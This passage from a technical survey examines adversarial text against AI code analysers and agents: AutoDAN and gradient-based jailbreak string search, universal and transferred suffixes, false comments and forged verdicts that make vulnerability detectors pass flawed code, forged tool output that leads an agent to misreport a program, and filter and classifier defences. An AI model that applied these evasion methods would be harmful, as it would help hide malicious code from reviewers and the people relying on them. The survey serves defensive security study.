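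They also had to change the test for success, so the search ends when the report describes the target program instead of the real one. Checking for refusal words would not work, because a model that resists the attack writes an accurate report instead of refusing. The new test is looser than the fitness score in one respect, since any wording that mentions the right behaviour passes, while the score favours one particular wording of the false report.

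The method requires *white-box access*, meaning that the attacker can see the model's internal values, usually because the developer has published the model. *Black-box access*, where the attacker sees only the model's answers, is not enough, because the fitness score depends on the probabilities of tokens that the attacker has chosen. The model would hardly ever produce many of these tokens, and ordinary answers do not reveal their probabilities.

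Memory is the other constraint. The graphics processor has to hold both the model and the intermediate results for every token of the conversation, so a larger model leaves less room for a long context. Crawford and colleagues put the limit for AutoDAN at about 8 billion parameters on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. None of the models in the original AutoDAN study had a context window large enough for the agent's conversation. These limits come from the search software and the hardware, so they do not show that larger models are harder to mislead.

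It is unclear how much the search contributed to the four successful attacks, because Crawford and colleagues do not report how often handwritten remarks succeeded. They note that trial and error can also produce remarks that work, and that the search is useful when the first few attempts fail. In later work, Crawford and McClure added a detector's verdict to the score so that the search would favour text that also evaded the detector.

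### Greedy coordinate gradient search

AutoDAN rearranges and rephrases sentences. Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced, starts with an arbitrary string and replaces one token at a time to improve the score.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a ten-token string has about a million possible single-token replacements at every step. Scoring them all would take far too long, so the method uses gradients to choose which ones to test.

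A gradient measures how a result responds to very small changes in the numbers that produce it. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers and then does only arithmetic on them, so it is possible to calculate how the score would respond if a particular token's numbers changed slightly. Developers also use gradients to train models, but in training they adjust the model, whereas this method keeps the model fixed and changes the input.

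One such calculation gives an estimate for every possible replacement at every position. The estimates are rough, because replacing a token changes its numbers a lot and the gradient is accurate only for tiny changes. The method therefore uses them only to make a shortlist, then calculates the exact score for a sample of the shortlisted replacements and adopts the best one.

In an invented example, the current string has a score of −4.02. Gradient estimates put one replacement at −3.0 and another at −3.4. The exact calculation gives −4.3 for the first, which is worse than the current string, and −3.6 for the second. The method adopts the second and starts the next step from the new string. It is called "greedy" because it takes the best tested replacement at each step without planning ahead, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time.

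This requires more access than AutoDAN does, since the attacker needs gradients as well as probabilities.

Zou and colleagues also looked for *universal* strings, which work on many requests. The search finds one by improving the total score across a set of requests. Against Llama 2, a string found using 25 harmful requests worked on 84 per cent of 100 new ones. The search can also add up scores from several models, which is meant to help the string transfer to others.

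Early transfer results varied greatly between models. Zou and colleagues found strings using two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then tested them on commercial models with 388 requests. At least one of the strings worked for 86.6 per cent of the requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9 per cent of those to GPT-4 and 2.1 per cent of those to Claude 2. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's output, which may explain why the strings transferred better to OpenAI's models.

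A longer search did not always help. In one search, transfer to other models improved during the first half and then declined, although the score on the source models kept improving slightly. The string was apparently *overfitting*, or adapting to quirks of the source models that other models did not share.

### Search against vulnerability detectors

Sun and colleagues applied greedy coordinate gradient search to vulnerability detectors. The attacker in their study has code with a known flaw that a detector has flagged, and wants the detector to pass the code with the flaw still in place.

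A detector's verdict is much shorter than a report, so the objective is simpler. The models had to label each function as vulnerable or benign. The search maximises the *log-odds* of the false label:

log P(benign) − log P(vulnerable)

If a model gives "vulnerable" a probability of 0.8 and "benign" 0.2, the log-odds of "benign" are about −1.39. If adversarial text changes these probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7, the log-odds rise to about 0.85. The sign matters most because the model's preferred label changes at zero. Sun and colleagues averaged this objective over a small set of flawed functions to find universal strings, which they then used unchanged on thousands of others.

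An unrestricted search would often produce text that breaks the program. Sun and colleagues therefore limited the search to four families of carrier: names in the code, comments, preprocessor text and code that can never run. Preprocessor text is instructions that the compiler handles before it translates the program. The researchers tested two variants of it, unused definitions and switched-off sections, for a total of five variants. Each carrier allows only certain characters. A name in C, for example, cannot contain spaces or punctuation.

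All 1,434 functions that could be compiled separately still compiled with four of the variants, and 90.9 per cent compiled after renaming. The researchers counted programs that no longer compiled as failed attacks. They did not run the programs, so the evidence that behaviour stayed the same comes from how they built the changes and from these compilation checks.

The main test covered six models and 5,000 flawed C and C++ functions from three public collections. The last two columns of the table give the share of each model's correct detections that at least one of the five variants overturned. Sun and colleagues found the *transferred* strings using a separate model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and the *direct* strings using the detector itself.

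| Model | Flawed functions flagged | Sound functions flagged | Overturned, transferred strings | Overturned, direct strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 16.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 70.0% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 99.0% | Not reported | 87.7% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 11.0% | 99.4% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.2% | 87.0% | Not tested |
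| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 54.4% | 44.0% | Not tested |

To check whether the search was necessary, Sun and colleagues also put random tokens in comments. These overturned 13.2 per cent of correct detections, compared with 91.5 per cent for an optimised string of the same length. The second figure matches the result for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (1,026 of 1,121 detections). Arbitrary text was therefore enough to change a few detections, but most of the effect came from the choice of tokens.

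The advantage of optimisation was less clear for names. Random renaming overturned between 7 and 30 per cent of detections, while names optimised on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B overturned only 4.7 per cent for CodeAstra and 1.3 per cent for StarCoder2.

Sun and colleagues also tried a much simpler attack that required no search. They inserted a comment containing a ready-made verdict in the format the detector was supposed to use, which overturned 55 to 99 per cent of detections, depending on the model. They treat this as a separate weakness because the model may be copying the verdict instead of misjudging the code, although the result is just as wrong for someone relying on the detector.

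### Complete resistance

CodeAstra, an open model that its developer trained specifically to find vulnerabilities, flagged 3,454 of the 5,000 flawed functions in their original form. Sun and colleagues then attacked each of the flagged functions with all five variants, using strings found by searching against CodeAstra itself.

The most effective variant, an unused definition, overturned 3,415 detections and left 39. Only four functions withstood all five variants. Complete resistance was therefore

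4 / 3,454 ≈ 0.12 per cent

and the attack success rate for the five variants together was the remaining 99.88 per cent. Measured against all 5,000 flawed functions, CodeAstra's recall fell from 69.1 to 0.08 per cent.

The combined rate applies only if the attacker can use whichever variant works on a given function. An attacker who can submit the code only once has to guess which variant will work, so the rates for single variants are more relevant. For the two commercial models, these were considerably lower than the combined rate.

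| Carrier | GPT-4o detections overturned | GPT-5-mini detections overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 31.1% | 10.6% |
| Comments | 65.5% | 18.3% |
| Switched-off sections | 71.6% | 28.1% |
| Unused definitions | 42.4% | 21.6% |
| Code that never runs | 19.1% | 17.6% |
| At least one of the five | 87.0% | 44.0% |

The variants often succeeded on the same functions. If they had succeeded independently, GPT-5-mini's complete resistance would have been the product of its five survival rates, or about 34 per cent, but it was 56 per cent. Some detections were evidently fragile under several kinds of attack, while others were stable under all of them. A sixth variant might therefore lower complete resistance by less than would be expected from its own success rate.

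CodeAstra's result is also weaker evidence about code analysis than it seems. The model flagged 69.1 per cent of the flawed functions and 70.0 per cent of 500 sound ones, which is no better than chance, so many of the 3,454 detections that the attack overturned were probably not based on recognising the flaw. Sun and colleagues question whether CodeAstra and GPT-5-mini are accurate enough to decide alone which code to accept. GPT-5-mini had the largest difference between the two rates, at 19 percentage points, and also resisted the attack best, but five models are too few to show that the two are connected.

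Every sound function that a model had cleared stayed cleared after the attack, which the researchers took as evidence that their attacks were precisely targeted. However, a string that pushed every verdict towards "benign" would produce the same result. The study does not report what happened to the sound functions that the models had wrongly flagged, which one would need to know to distinguish the two explanations.

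### Transfer from a surrogate model

The search needs white-box access, which nobody outside OpenAI has to GPT-4o or GPT-5-mini. The attacks on these models used strings found by searching on a *surrogate*, a stand-in model that the attacker can examine, in this case Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Most of the work takes place on the attacker's own computer, and the company running the target sees only the finished code.

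Attacks sometimes succeeded more often when the names were optimised on a larger surrogate model. When Sun and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, names optimised on two very small models from the same family overturned 6 to 7 per cent of detections. Those from the 14-billion-parameter model overturned 26.9 per cent, and those from the target itself overturned 92.6 per cent. Against GPT-5-mini, switching the surrogate from the 14-billion-parameter model to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B raised the success rate only from 10.6 to 13.4 per cent.

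Transferred strings sometimes worked better than strings found by searching directly on the target. For Llama 3.1, transferred strings in comments overturned 64.5 per cent of detections and direct ones 42.0 per cent. The search on Llama had all the information it needed, so it must have missed strings that would have worked. Sun and colleagues think that the search on the surrogate probably found weaknesses that several models share. For CodeAstra, transferred strings in switched-off sections overturned 42.6 per cent of detections and direct ones 16.6 per cent. The researchers suspect that the direct search became stuck in that case. They did not examine this on CodeAstra, but when they recorded a search on the surrogate, the score improved steadily for names, while for comments it soon stopped improving and fluctuated.

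Transferred names overturned only 4.7 per cent of CodeAstra's detections, while direct ones overturned 85.4 per cent, so a test using only transferred names might have suggested that the model was robust to renaming. A failed attack of either type may reflect a poor search rather than a robust model. The rates also vary between searches. When the researchers repeated the direct search with different example functions, the rate for CodeAstra averaged 80.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Most of the other figures come from a single search.

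Nobody has fully explained why some strings transfer and others do not. For *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 jailbreak strings on each of four small models. They examined the *refusal direction*, the average difference between a model's internal values for harmful and harmless requests. Strings that moved these values further away from refusal were more likely to work on other requests. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a much weaker predictor of transfer. Some strings failed on the request they were generated for but worked on others.

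These findings may not apply to vulnerability detectors. Getting a detector to call flawed code safe does not involve bypassing a refusal, so the refusal direction may be irrelevant. Sun and colleagues did not look for a corresponding direction that separates "vulnerable" from "benign".

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), a study of general agents, found much less transfer to recent commercial models. It used simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tasks, in which an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specific unwanted action. Strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded in 22 to 36 per cent of runs on larger Qwen models, but in fewer than 2 per cent on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

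Both studies tested attacks on GPT-5-mini, with a combined success rate of 44 per cent in one and less than 2 per cent in the other. Part of the difference comes from counting, because the 44 per cent includes any success among five variants, while single variants succeeded 11 to 28 per cent of the time. The attacker's tasks also differ in difficulty. Changing a verdict between two labels may be easy, especially when the model was already unsure, whereas an unwanted action requires the agent to choose the right tool and supply the right details. A false report in prose, like the one about the hello-world program, is probably between the two in difficulty, but neither study tested one.

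### Readable and unreadable text

AutoDAN's prompts are ordinary sentences, while greedy coordinate gradient search usually produces a jumble of word fragments and symbols. Liu and colleagues measured the difference with *perplexity*, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. Across the target models, average perplexity ranged from 39 to 54 for AutoDAN's prompts and from 459 to 1,532 for those from gradient search. A filter that rejected prompts with high perplexity cut the success rate of gradient search on Llama 2 from 45 per cent to zero, but did not change AutoDAN's. They tested the filter on English prose, so the figures do not measure how well such a filter would work on source code.

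The readable prompts also transferred better to other models. AutoDAN's prompts from Vicuna worked on Guanaco in 70.6 per cent of cases, compared with 11.9 per cent for gradient search. Liu and colleagues suggest that meaningful sentences exploit weaknesses that many models share, while a string built from one model's gradients depends more on that model. But only 6.4 per cent of AutoDAN's prompts from Vicuna worked on Llama 2.

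A person or a model can check a readable comment against the program's code, but an unreadable string contains no claim to check. A person who notices such a string may not realise what it is for, although it does look odd. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their optimised names are often unnatural and that a project's naming rules or style checks might catch them. Their success rates are based on the assumption that no such checks take place.

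A second language model can also produce readable text. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), an attacking model repeatedly rewrites a prompt after seeing the target's answers, and often finds a jailbreak in fewer than 20 attempts with only black-box access. Hofer and colleagues adapted a successor of this method to agents and compared it with gradient search on 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal. Against Qwen3-4B, universal text from the attacking model succeeded in 45.2 per cent of runs, compared with 24.1 per cent for universal text from gradient search.

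Against GPT-5, the attacking model succeeded in only 4.7 per cent of runs. But its texts worked at least once on 30 per cent of the 80 combinations, so an attacker who can try repeatedly is more likely to succeed than the average suggests. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as the attacking model cut the success rate against Qwen3-4B from 45.2 to 10.7 per cent. Attacking models sometimes refused to help, or wrote an injection that contained an explicit warning to the target not to trust it.

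Hofer and colleagues also tested how much the gradients contribute by proposing replacements at random while keeping the rest of the search the same. On two of the four groups of tasks, this version succeeded in about 33 per cent of runs, compared with about 25 per cent for the version with gradients. This is compatible with the gap that Sun and colleagues found between random and optimised comments, because the random tokens in Sun and colleagues' comparison involved no search, whereas Hofer and colleagues still tested each random replacement and kept the best. The comparison by Sun and colleagues therefore shows that searching helps, but not that gradients are the reason it does.

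## What makes an attack succeed or fail

Thornton's false comments had almost no effect, while adversarial text in other studies overturned more than 90 per cent of correct answers. The studies differ in their models, programs, attackers and ways of counting, so a difference between two rates rarely has a single cause. The best evidence on any factor comes from an experiment that varied only that factor. Such experiments exist for some factors, including whether the attacker can revise the text. For others, such as how closely the text matches an agent's message format, the evidence is mainly comparisons between studies.

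### Whether the model can check a claim

Schefold proposed an explanation for why false text had little effect in Thornton's test but more elsewhere. A model that has source code can check a comment against the code and reject the comment if they conflict. In bytecode, strings are among the few things a model can easily read, so it relies on them even when they are false.

Melo and colleagues varied the description of a code change without altering the code, and found that claims about things outside the project worked best. The description also affected whether a model checked anything. GPT-5.4-nano looked at the list of changed files about three times as often when the description listed many harmless edits as when it contained a supposed expert's assessment of the same code.

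*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) found a similar weakness with comments. It tested four vulnerability detectors on functions with a visible null-pointer dereference, a flaw in which a program uses a memory address that may be empty, usually causing a crash. The successful comments claimed that something outside the function made the dangerous case impossible, which the detectors could not verify from the code they had. In a related test, one detector correctly identified the fact that would decide whether a function was dangerous, but accepted a false version of that fact from a comment.

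*CodeCrash* fits the proposal less well. The models it tested had all the code they needed to refute the false comments, but their accuracy still fell. Some of the agents that Melo and colleagues tested also accepted claims they could have checked by opening another file. A model that can check a claim must therefore also recognise that the claim needs checking, and then check it.

Claims that a model cannot check also vary in how often they succeed. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's four detectors could verify neither invented test results nor a plain one-line note, but across the four, the test results overturned 46.4 per cent of correct detections and the note overturned 68.7 per cent. One detector reasoned that passing tests might not cover every real situation. Supporting evidence can apparently make a false claim less convincing if the model can identify the limits of that kind of evidence.

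In Schefold's smaller test, the models did much better when they had source code. This is consistent with the proposal, but the improvement may not come from being able to check the strings, because source code also makes the theft much easier to find.

### Cloudflare's experiment on comments and file size

Cloudflare tested how the amount of false text affects an attack's success. In 18,400 calls, seven unnamed models classified its 100 malicious or abusive Workers scripts with different numbers of false safety comments added. Cloudflare called some of the models "frontier" (a company's most capable) and the others "non-frontier" (faster and cheaper).

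An earlier round of 2,700 calls used extracts of about 2,000 tokens, with the comments in a block at the top. In that round, large numbers of comments made detection more likely for most of the non-frontier models. The larger experiment used whole scripts and spread the comments through them.

The number of comments affected models differently. One non-frontier model's detection rate fell from 90 per cent on the original scripts to 67 per cent with only 20 comments. At 1,000 comments or more, some models' detection rates moved back towards their original level, apparently because the repetition looked suspicious. With that many comments, another non-frontier model flagged 91 per cent of scripts, and the detection rate of one frontier model, which small numbers of comments had hardly affected, rose from 67 to 76 per cent. A third non-frontier model detected fewer scripts with any number of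 comments than with none. The language of the comments also made a difference, as 1,000 comments in Russian raised one model's detection rate by 14 percentage points.

These comparisons are fairly direct because the researchers added different numbers of comments to the same set of scripts. However, some frontier models returned garbled text or refusals when 1,000 or more comments were added. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers from its detection rates by comment share, but an automated scanner would still need a way to handle those scripts.

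Cloudflare concluded that false comments work best when they are a very small part of the file. When they made up less than 1 per cent of it, average detection was 53.3 per cent, compared with 67.3 per cent for the original scripts. When they made up more than 25 per cent, average detection was 99 per cent.

File size could explain much of this pattern. The models detected nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12 to 18 per cent of those over 3 megabytes, whatever the comments said. Size also determines the comment share. Four kilobytes of added comments make up about 0.1 per cent of a 3-megabyte file, but more than a quarter of a file that was originally 10 kilobytes. The group with the smallest comment share will therefore contain most of the large files, which the models tend to miss anyway.

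An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that comments make no difference at all. Of 100 malicious scripts, 62 are small and the models catch all of them, while 38 are large and the models catch 15 per cent. The original detection rate is

(62 + 0.15 × 38) / 100 = 67.7 per cent

Now someone adds the same comments to every script. They make up less than 1 per cent of all 38 large scripts and of 31 of the small ones. Detection in this group is

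(31 + 0.15 × 38) / 69 ≈ 53.2 per cent

and in the other 31 small scripts it is 100 per cent. These figures are almost the same as Cloudflare's, although the comments in the example do nothing.

A fairer test compares files of similar size with and without comments. Cloudflare published this comparison, and in one size group, adding 20 comments raised detection by 4.9 points. One model's fall from 90 to 67 per cent is therefore better evidence than the 1 per cent threshold that comments can mislead.

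The effect of file size has more than one possible cause. The models' input limits ranged from 376 kilobytes to 2.8 megabytes, so none could have received a complete file of more than 3 megabytes. Cloudflare shortened 47 scripts to fit, which may sometimes have removed the malicious part. But it also reports that models missed malicious code that did fit, when thousands of lines of ordinary library code surrounded it. Schefold found almost no correlation between size and detection across nine deceptive contracts, but the largest was only 16.7 kilobytes.

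All 100 scripts were malicious or abusive, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. The models may have reached the 99 per cent detection rate by recognising malicious code, or only by flagging any file full of comments addressed to an AI system.

### Fixed and adaptive text

Wu and Nita-Rotaru compared fixed and adaptive comments on the same 125 functions. To make the functions, they turned fixes for real flaws into programming tasks and had a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, write code for each task that worked but contained a null-pointer dereference. For the adaptive comments, the same model read the detector's explanation of the flaw, wrote ten different comments in response, and revised them up to five times. The fixed comment was one short statement that the pointer was safe.

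| Detector and its underlying model | Overturned by one fixed comment | Overturned by the first ten tailored comments | Overturned after up to five revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul (Qwen3-4B) | 10.5% | 81.7% | 97.4% |
| VulnLLM-R (Qwen2.5-7B) | 6.3% | 62.8% | 91.2% |
| Vul-RAG (GPT-4o-mini) | 2.6% | 43.2% | 95.5% |
| VulTrial (GPT-4o) | 17.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The rates cover only the flaws that each detector had caught without a comment, between 98 and 115 of the 125. For three of the four detectors, most of the increase came from the first tailored comments, before any revision. A similar attack, tested on 70 use-after-free flaws, in which a program uses memory it has already released, overturned between 73.1 and 100 per cent of correct detections.

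Besides tailoring, the columns differed in how many attempts the attacker had. The attacker had one attempt with the fixed comment, up to ten with the first tailored comments, and up to 60 in the full attack. More attempts help if a detector's verdict varies by chance, and VulTrial's did. Without comments, it caught 105 of the 125 flaws in one experiment and 98 in the other. Some of the successes may therefore have come from repetition alone.

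The pull-request study by Mitropoulos and colleagues tested whether feedback helped beyond allowing repeated attempts, and found that extra attempts without the reviewer's responses achieved much less. Its October version, *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), also tried descriptions based on templates from earlier research. Unlike the revised descriptions, these were ineffective and sometimes made the reviewer more suspicious. Both studies therefore show that adaptive text is much more effective, but only the pull-request study controls for the number of attempts.

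Of the flaws that each model had caught without comments, it missed between 1 and 23 per cent when Thornton's basic adversarial comments were added, depending on the model. The range for Wu and Nita-Rotaru's fixed comment, measured the same way, was 2.6 to 17.3 per cent. The two studies' results for fixed comments are therefore similar, which makes Thornton's look less surprising. Some of the changed answers in both studies are probably random.

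An attack's result can vary between runs, so a single run can mislead. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes a test in which a planted safety comment made RepoAudit, an agent that audits whole projects, drop a genuine finding in one of three runs. A study that ran the test once could have reported either complete success or complete failure.

### Message format and truncation

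Injected text may work better if it matches the format that the model or its harness expects. Sun and colleagues put a ready-made verdict in a comment, which had a much larger effect than Thornton found. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* compares the two results and suggests they differed because text in the detector's own answer format did more than text arguing that the code was safe.

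This is plausible, but it is inferred from two studies with different models, programs and denominators. A direct test would give the same detector the same false verdict in its own answer format and in ordinary prose. Crawford and colleagues copied their agent's tool-call format for the forged record but report no attempt with a different format, so their four successes do not show how much the match contributed. The closest direct evidence comes from outside program analysis, where Ye and colleagues found that a text's style affects which role a model assigns to it.

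Truncation, the cutting of text that exceeds a limit, can help the attacker or the defender, depending on which text the tool or harness cuts. The hello-world attack fails if Ghidra cuts off the forged record. In Cloudflare's experiment, truncation may instead have removed evidence against the program. An analyst may not know which text was cut unless the agent reports it.

### Access to other tools

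A model with more tools can gather more evidence, but it may not use it well. In Crawford and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-120B called an additional tool, found the real program's greeting, and still reported the wrong program.

The number of tool calls an agent makes is a poor guide to how well it resists an attack, and what it looks for seems to matter more. Among Melo and colleagues' eight reviewers, DeepSeek V4-Flash typically made the most calls but rejected far fewer flawed changes than Claude Opus 4.7, which made about as many calls as Grok Code Fast, one of the weakest reviewers. GPT-5.5 investigated extensively and did well.

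Adding components to a detector can also give adversarial text new ways to affect the result. Vul-RAG, one of Wu and Nita-Rotaru's detectors, looks up similar past vulnerabilities before it judges a function. In half of the successful attacks on it, the comment changed the search results so that the record behind the original warning no longer appeared. In VulTrial, several agents debate each suspected flaw, and one of them defends the code. In 30 per cent of the successful attacks on VulTrial, the agent looking for flaws still objected, but the defending agent used the false comment as an argument and won the debate. The detectors used different underlying models, so the results do not show that either design is generally weaker than a single model.

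Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026), in *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, tested how much a decompiler helps agents. They gave each agent up to three attempts at each of 24 binaries from hacking contests held in 2025. To solve a binary, the agent had to work out the secret input that it checks for. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.5, solved 15 with a decompiler and 17 without one. Codex CLI, running on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, solved 14 either way.

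Only four puzzles had different outcomes with and without the decompiler. An agent solved three of them only without it, and one only with it. Four puzzles are too few to show that a decompiler does harm, but the small difference suggests that these agents could manage without one. They used the decompiler mainly to navigate the program, and they read the machine instructions for the details.

### Errors without false text

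The same experiment shows that an agent can go wrong without any false statement about the program. Nishizaka and colleagues read the logs of the failed attempts and identified four recurring weaknesses. One was over-trust in observations, where the agent treated a tool's output or its own earlier guess as fact without checking it enough. They found this in 13 of the 41 cases in which an agent failed a puzzle, counting runs with and without a decompiler separately. The 13 cases came from four puzzles.

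In one of these puzzles, the decompiled code appeared to check the input in a function that never ran, and several agents derived an incorrect solution from that function. Another program contained numbers typical of ciphers it did not use, and agents misidentified its cipher. When later evidence conflicted with such a conclusion, the agents tended to explain the evidence away, much as GPT-OSS-120B had attributed unexplained code to reuse by the programmer.

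The contest organisers planted some of these false clues, so the puzzles are not a sample of ordinary software. Identifying the weaknesses also depended on the researchers' interpretation of the logs, although two people classified the failures independently and then resolved their disagreements.

*Trust Me, I Know This Function* (Bernstein, Beste and colleagues, 2025) shows that code alone can cause errors. Common functions appear many times in a language model's training data, and the model may recognise the general form of one but overlook its details. For example, a function may look like a standard test for vowels but omit the letter u. A model that treats it as the standard version will predict the wrong result for that letter. If the program then branches on that result, the model will also be wrong about which code runs.

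The researchers asked three models to predict the output of 50 short Python programs. They tested each program in its original form, with a familiar function added, and with a slightly altered version of that function added. The added function never changed the program's output. They used ten altered functions and ran each combination ten times.

| Model | Correct on original programs | Correct with the standard function | Correct with the altered function |
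|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 93.5% | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 77.2% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.2% | 88.2% | 24.1% |

The researchers added the standard function as a control. Accuracy stayed high, so the extra code was not too difficult for the models. They failed on the altered version because they missed the change.

The names in a function explain little of the effect. When the researchers replaced them all with random characters, accuracy on the altered programs rose only from 11.7 to 18.9 per cent. A detailed warning with an example of the problem left average accuracy unchanged at 16.7 per cent. The altered functions still misled the models after translation into C, Rust and Go.

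The researchers chose functions that had already misled GPT-4o, so these rates do not mean that models overlook most small bugs. In two trials of 1,000 attempts, their software found only 81 and 88 functions that worked. The low accuracy shows how consistently a selected function can mislead models, including those not used to select it.

Reasoning models caught most of the altered functions in the 2025 paper's exploratory test. One function that still fooled them reduced their average accuracy from 100 to 13 per cent, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 20 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1 at zero. In their abstract for the 2026 NDSS security conference, Bernstein and colleagues describe the attack as effective against reasoning models, but the test supports this only for a minority of the altered functions.

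Both studies affect how to interpret experiments on adversarial text. If a model misreads a program that contains a false comment, the code itself may have caused some of the error. Only a comparison with the same program without the comment can separate the effect of the comment from that of the code.

### Model capability

More capable models usually resist attacks better, but models differ in so many ways that comparing them gives only indirect evidence that capability is the reason. In Melo and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected more than about 70 per cent of the flawed changes under every type of description, while weaker reviewers rejected less than 40 per cent under the most effective types. The weaker models were not all vulnerable to the same descriptions. When the description appealed to the suffering of customers, Grok Code Fast rejected only 10 per cent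 of the changes, while DeepSeek V4-Flash responded to the urgency by reasoning for longer and rejected 80 per cent.

Newer models are not always less suggestible. Alexopoulos and colleagues replaced a neutral request with a false claim that the file was free of the flaw. The share of flawed files that each model flagged then fell by 21.9 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 16.2 for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 6.9 for Claude Opus 4.5.

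The baseline makes even these figures hard to interpret. After the neutral request, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 95.7 per cent of the flawed files but also 88.0 per cent of the repaired ones. After the false claim, it flagged 88.8 and 71.2 per cent, so the difference grew from 7.7 to 17.6 percentage points. The claim made the model less ready to flag any file, but the model distinguished slightly better between flawed and repaired ones. Some warnings about repaired files may also have been correct, because those files could contain other flaws.

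A model that responds little to a fixed claim may still be vulnerable to an adaptive attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also among the models used in the two automated reviewers that accepted nearly all the flawed pull requests when the attacker could revise the descriptions.

The effect of extended reasoning is easier to isolate, because Schefold tested several models with and without it. On deceptive contracts, extended reasoning raised GPT-5.2's detection rate from 30.7 to 51.5 per cent. Claude Opus's rate rose only from 73.0 to 75.6 per cent, and Claude Sonnet's fell slightly, from 64.1 to 63.0. When Claude Sonnet found the drain, it dismissed the drain as harmless in 13.5 per cent of cases with extended reasoning and 6.4 per cent without. Longer reasoning can evidently help a model follow difficult code, but it also gives the model more opportunity to come up with an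 innocent explanation.

### Comparing rates between studies

The main studies counted different attempts, so their headline figures do not form a ranking.

| Study | Attempts counted | Type of attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton | All flawed programs, whether or not the model first caught the flaw | Fixed comments | No model's detection rate changed by more than about 5 points |
| Cloudflare | Malicious or abusive scripts, including those the model first missed | Fixed comments in varying numbers | One model's detection fell from 90 to 67 per cent |
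| Sun and colleagues | Flaws caught in the clean code | Best of five transferred strings | 44.0 to 99.7 per cent overturned |
| Wu and Nita-Rotaru | Flaws caught in the clean code | Adaptive comments, up to 60 attempts | 91.2 to 100 per cent overturned |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 29 changes that the reviewer rejected without misleading text | Adaptive descriptions | At least 28 accepted |
| Melo and colleagues | 1,062 changes that had misled at least one of two weaker models | Fixed descriptions | Best three reviewers rejected more than about 70 per cent under every type |
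| Bernstein and colleagues | Programs that the models usually read correctly | Altered code that had misled GPT-4o | 8.9 to 24.1 per cent read correctly |
| Crawford and colleagues | Four small programs | Text found by searching on one of the two models | Both models misled on all four |

The highest success rates come from studies that counted only cases the model answered correctly without the attack, and that let the attacker choose among several texts or revise them. These methods are reasonable for measuring what a determined attacker can achieve, but it would be wrong to apply the resulting rates to a comment that someone copied into a script without testing it, as apparently happened with FRUITSHELL.

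### Current models

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, are among the newest models in these studies. Both did comparatively well in Melo and colleagues' test, but the attacker used only fixed descriptions. The tests with stronger attackers used older models. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's most capable detector ran on GPT-4o, the adaptive pull-request attack was tested on Claude 4.5-generation models, and Crawford and colleagues tested the forged tool output only on two open models from 2025. None of the studies in the table covers the leading models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

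General tests of prompt injection can only partly fill this gap, because they often measure whether an agent takes an action the attacker wants. GPT-5-mini, for example, almost never took such an action in response to Hofer and colleagues' transferred strings, but Sun and colleagues' strings often changed its verdicts on code. A newer model might very rarely take unwanted actions and still write false reports about programs.

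## Detecting and removing adversarial text

Some defences screen text before the model reads it and either flag or delete the suspicious parts. Others leave the text in place and try to make the model give it less authority. Both are harder in program analysis because the untrusted text is also evidence the agent needs to analyse the program.

### A pattern filter and a classifier

Crawford and McClure built two detectors for the kind of forged tool output that made an agent describe the wrong program. Both examine the analysis tools' output before it reaches the agent's model.

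The pattern filter is a short rule that searches for text that looks like the markers between turns in a conversation. If it finds a match, it can stop the analysis before anything reaches the model. The rule is fast, and an analyst can easily see why it raised an alarm. But it matches only the forms its writer anticipated, while a language model may treat many variations of a marker as real.

The classifier learns from examples instead. It passes the tool output through a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and averages the model's internal values into 2,048 numbers that represent the whole text. A small neural network turns these numbers into a probability that the text is adversarial. Training changes only this network and leaves the language model "frozen", so a modest number of examples can be enough. Crawford and McClure used tool output from 100 benign and 40 adversarial programs, and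 set aside 15 per cent of it for the final test.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| Classifier | 0.833 | 1.000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of adversarial texts that the detector catches. In this test, every alarm from the pattern filter was correct, but the filter missed two in five adversarial texts, so the absence of an alarm was weak evidence that a text was safe. The classifier caught every adversarial text, but one in six of its alarms was false.

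These figures rest on very few examples. Crawford and McClure do not give the size of the test set, but their published ratios fit 41 texts, five of them adversarial. If so, the classifier caught all five and raised one false alarm, and the filter caught three. A detector that catches 60 per cent of attacks in the long run would still catch all five about 8 per cent of the time, so the classifier's perfect recall is weak evidence.

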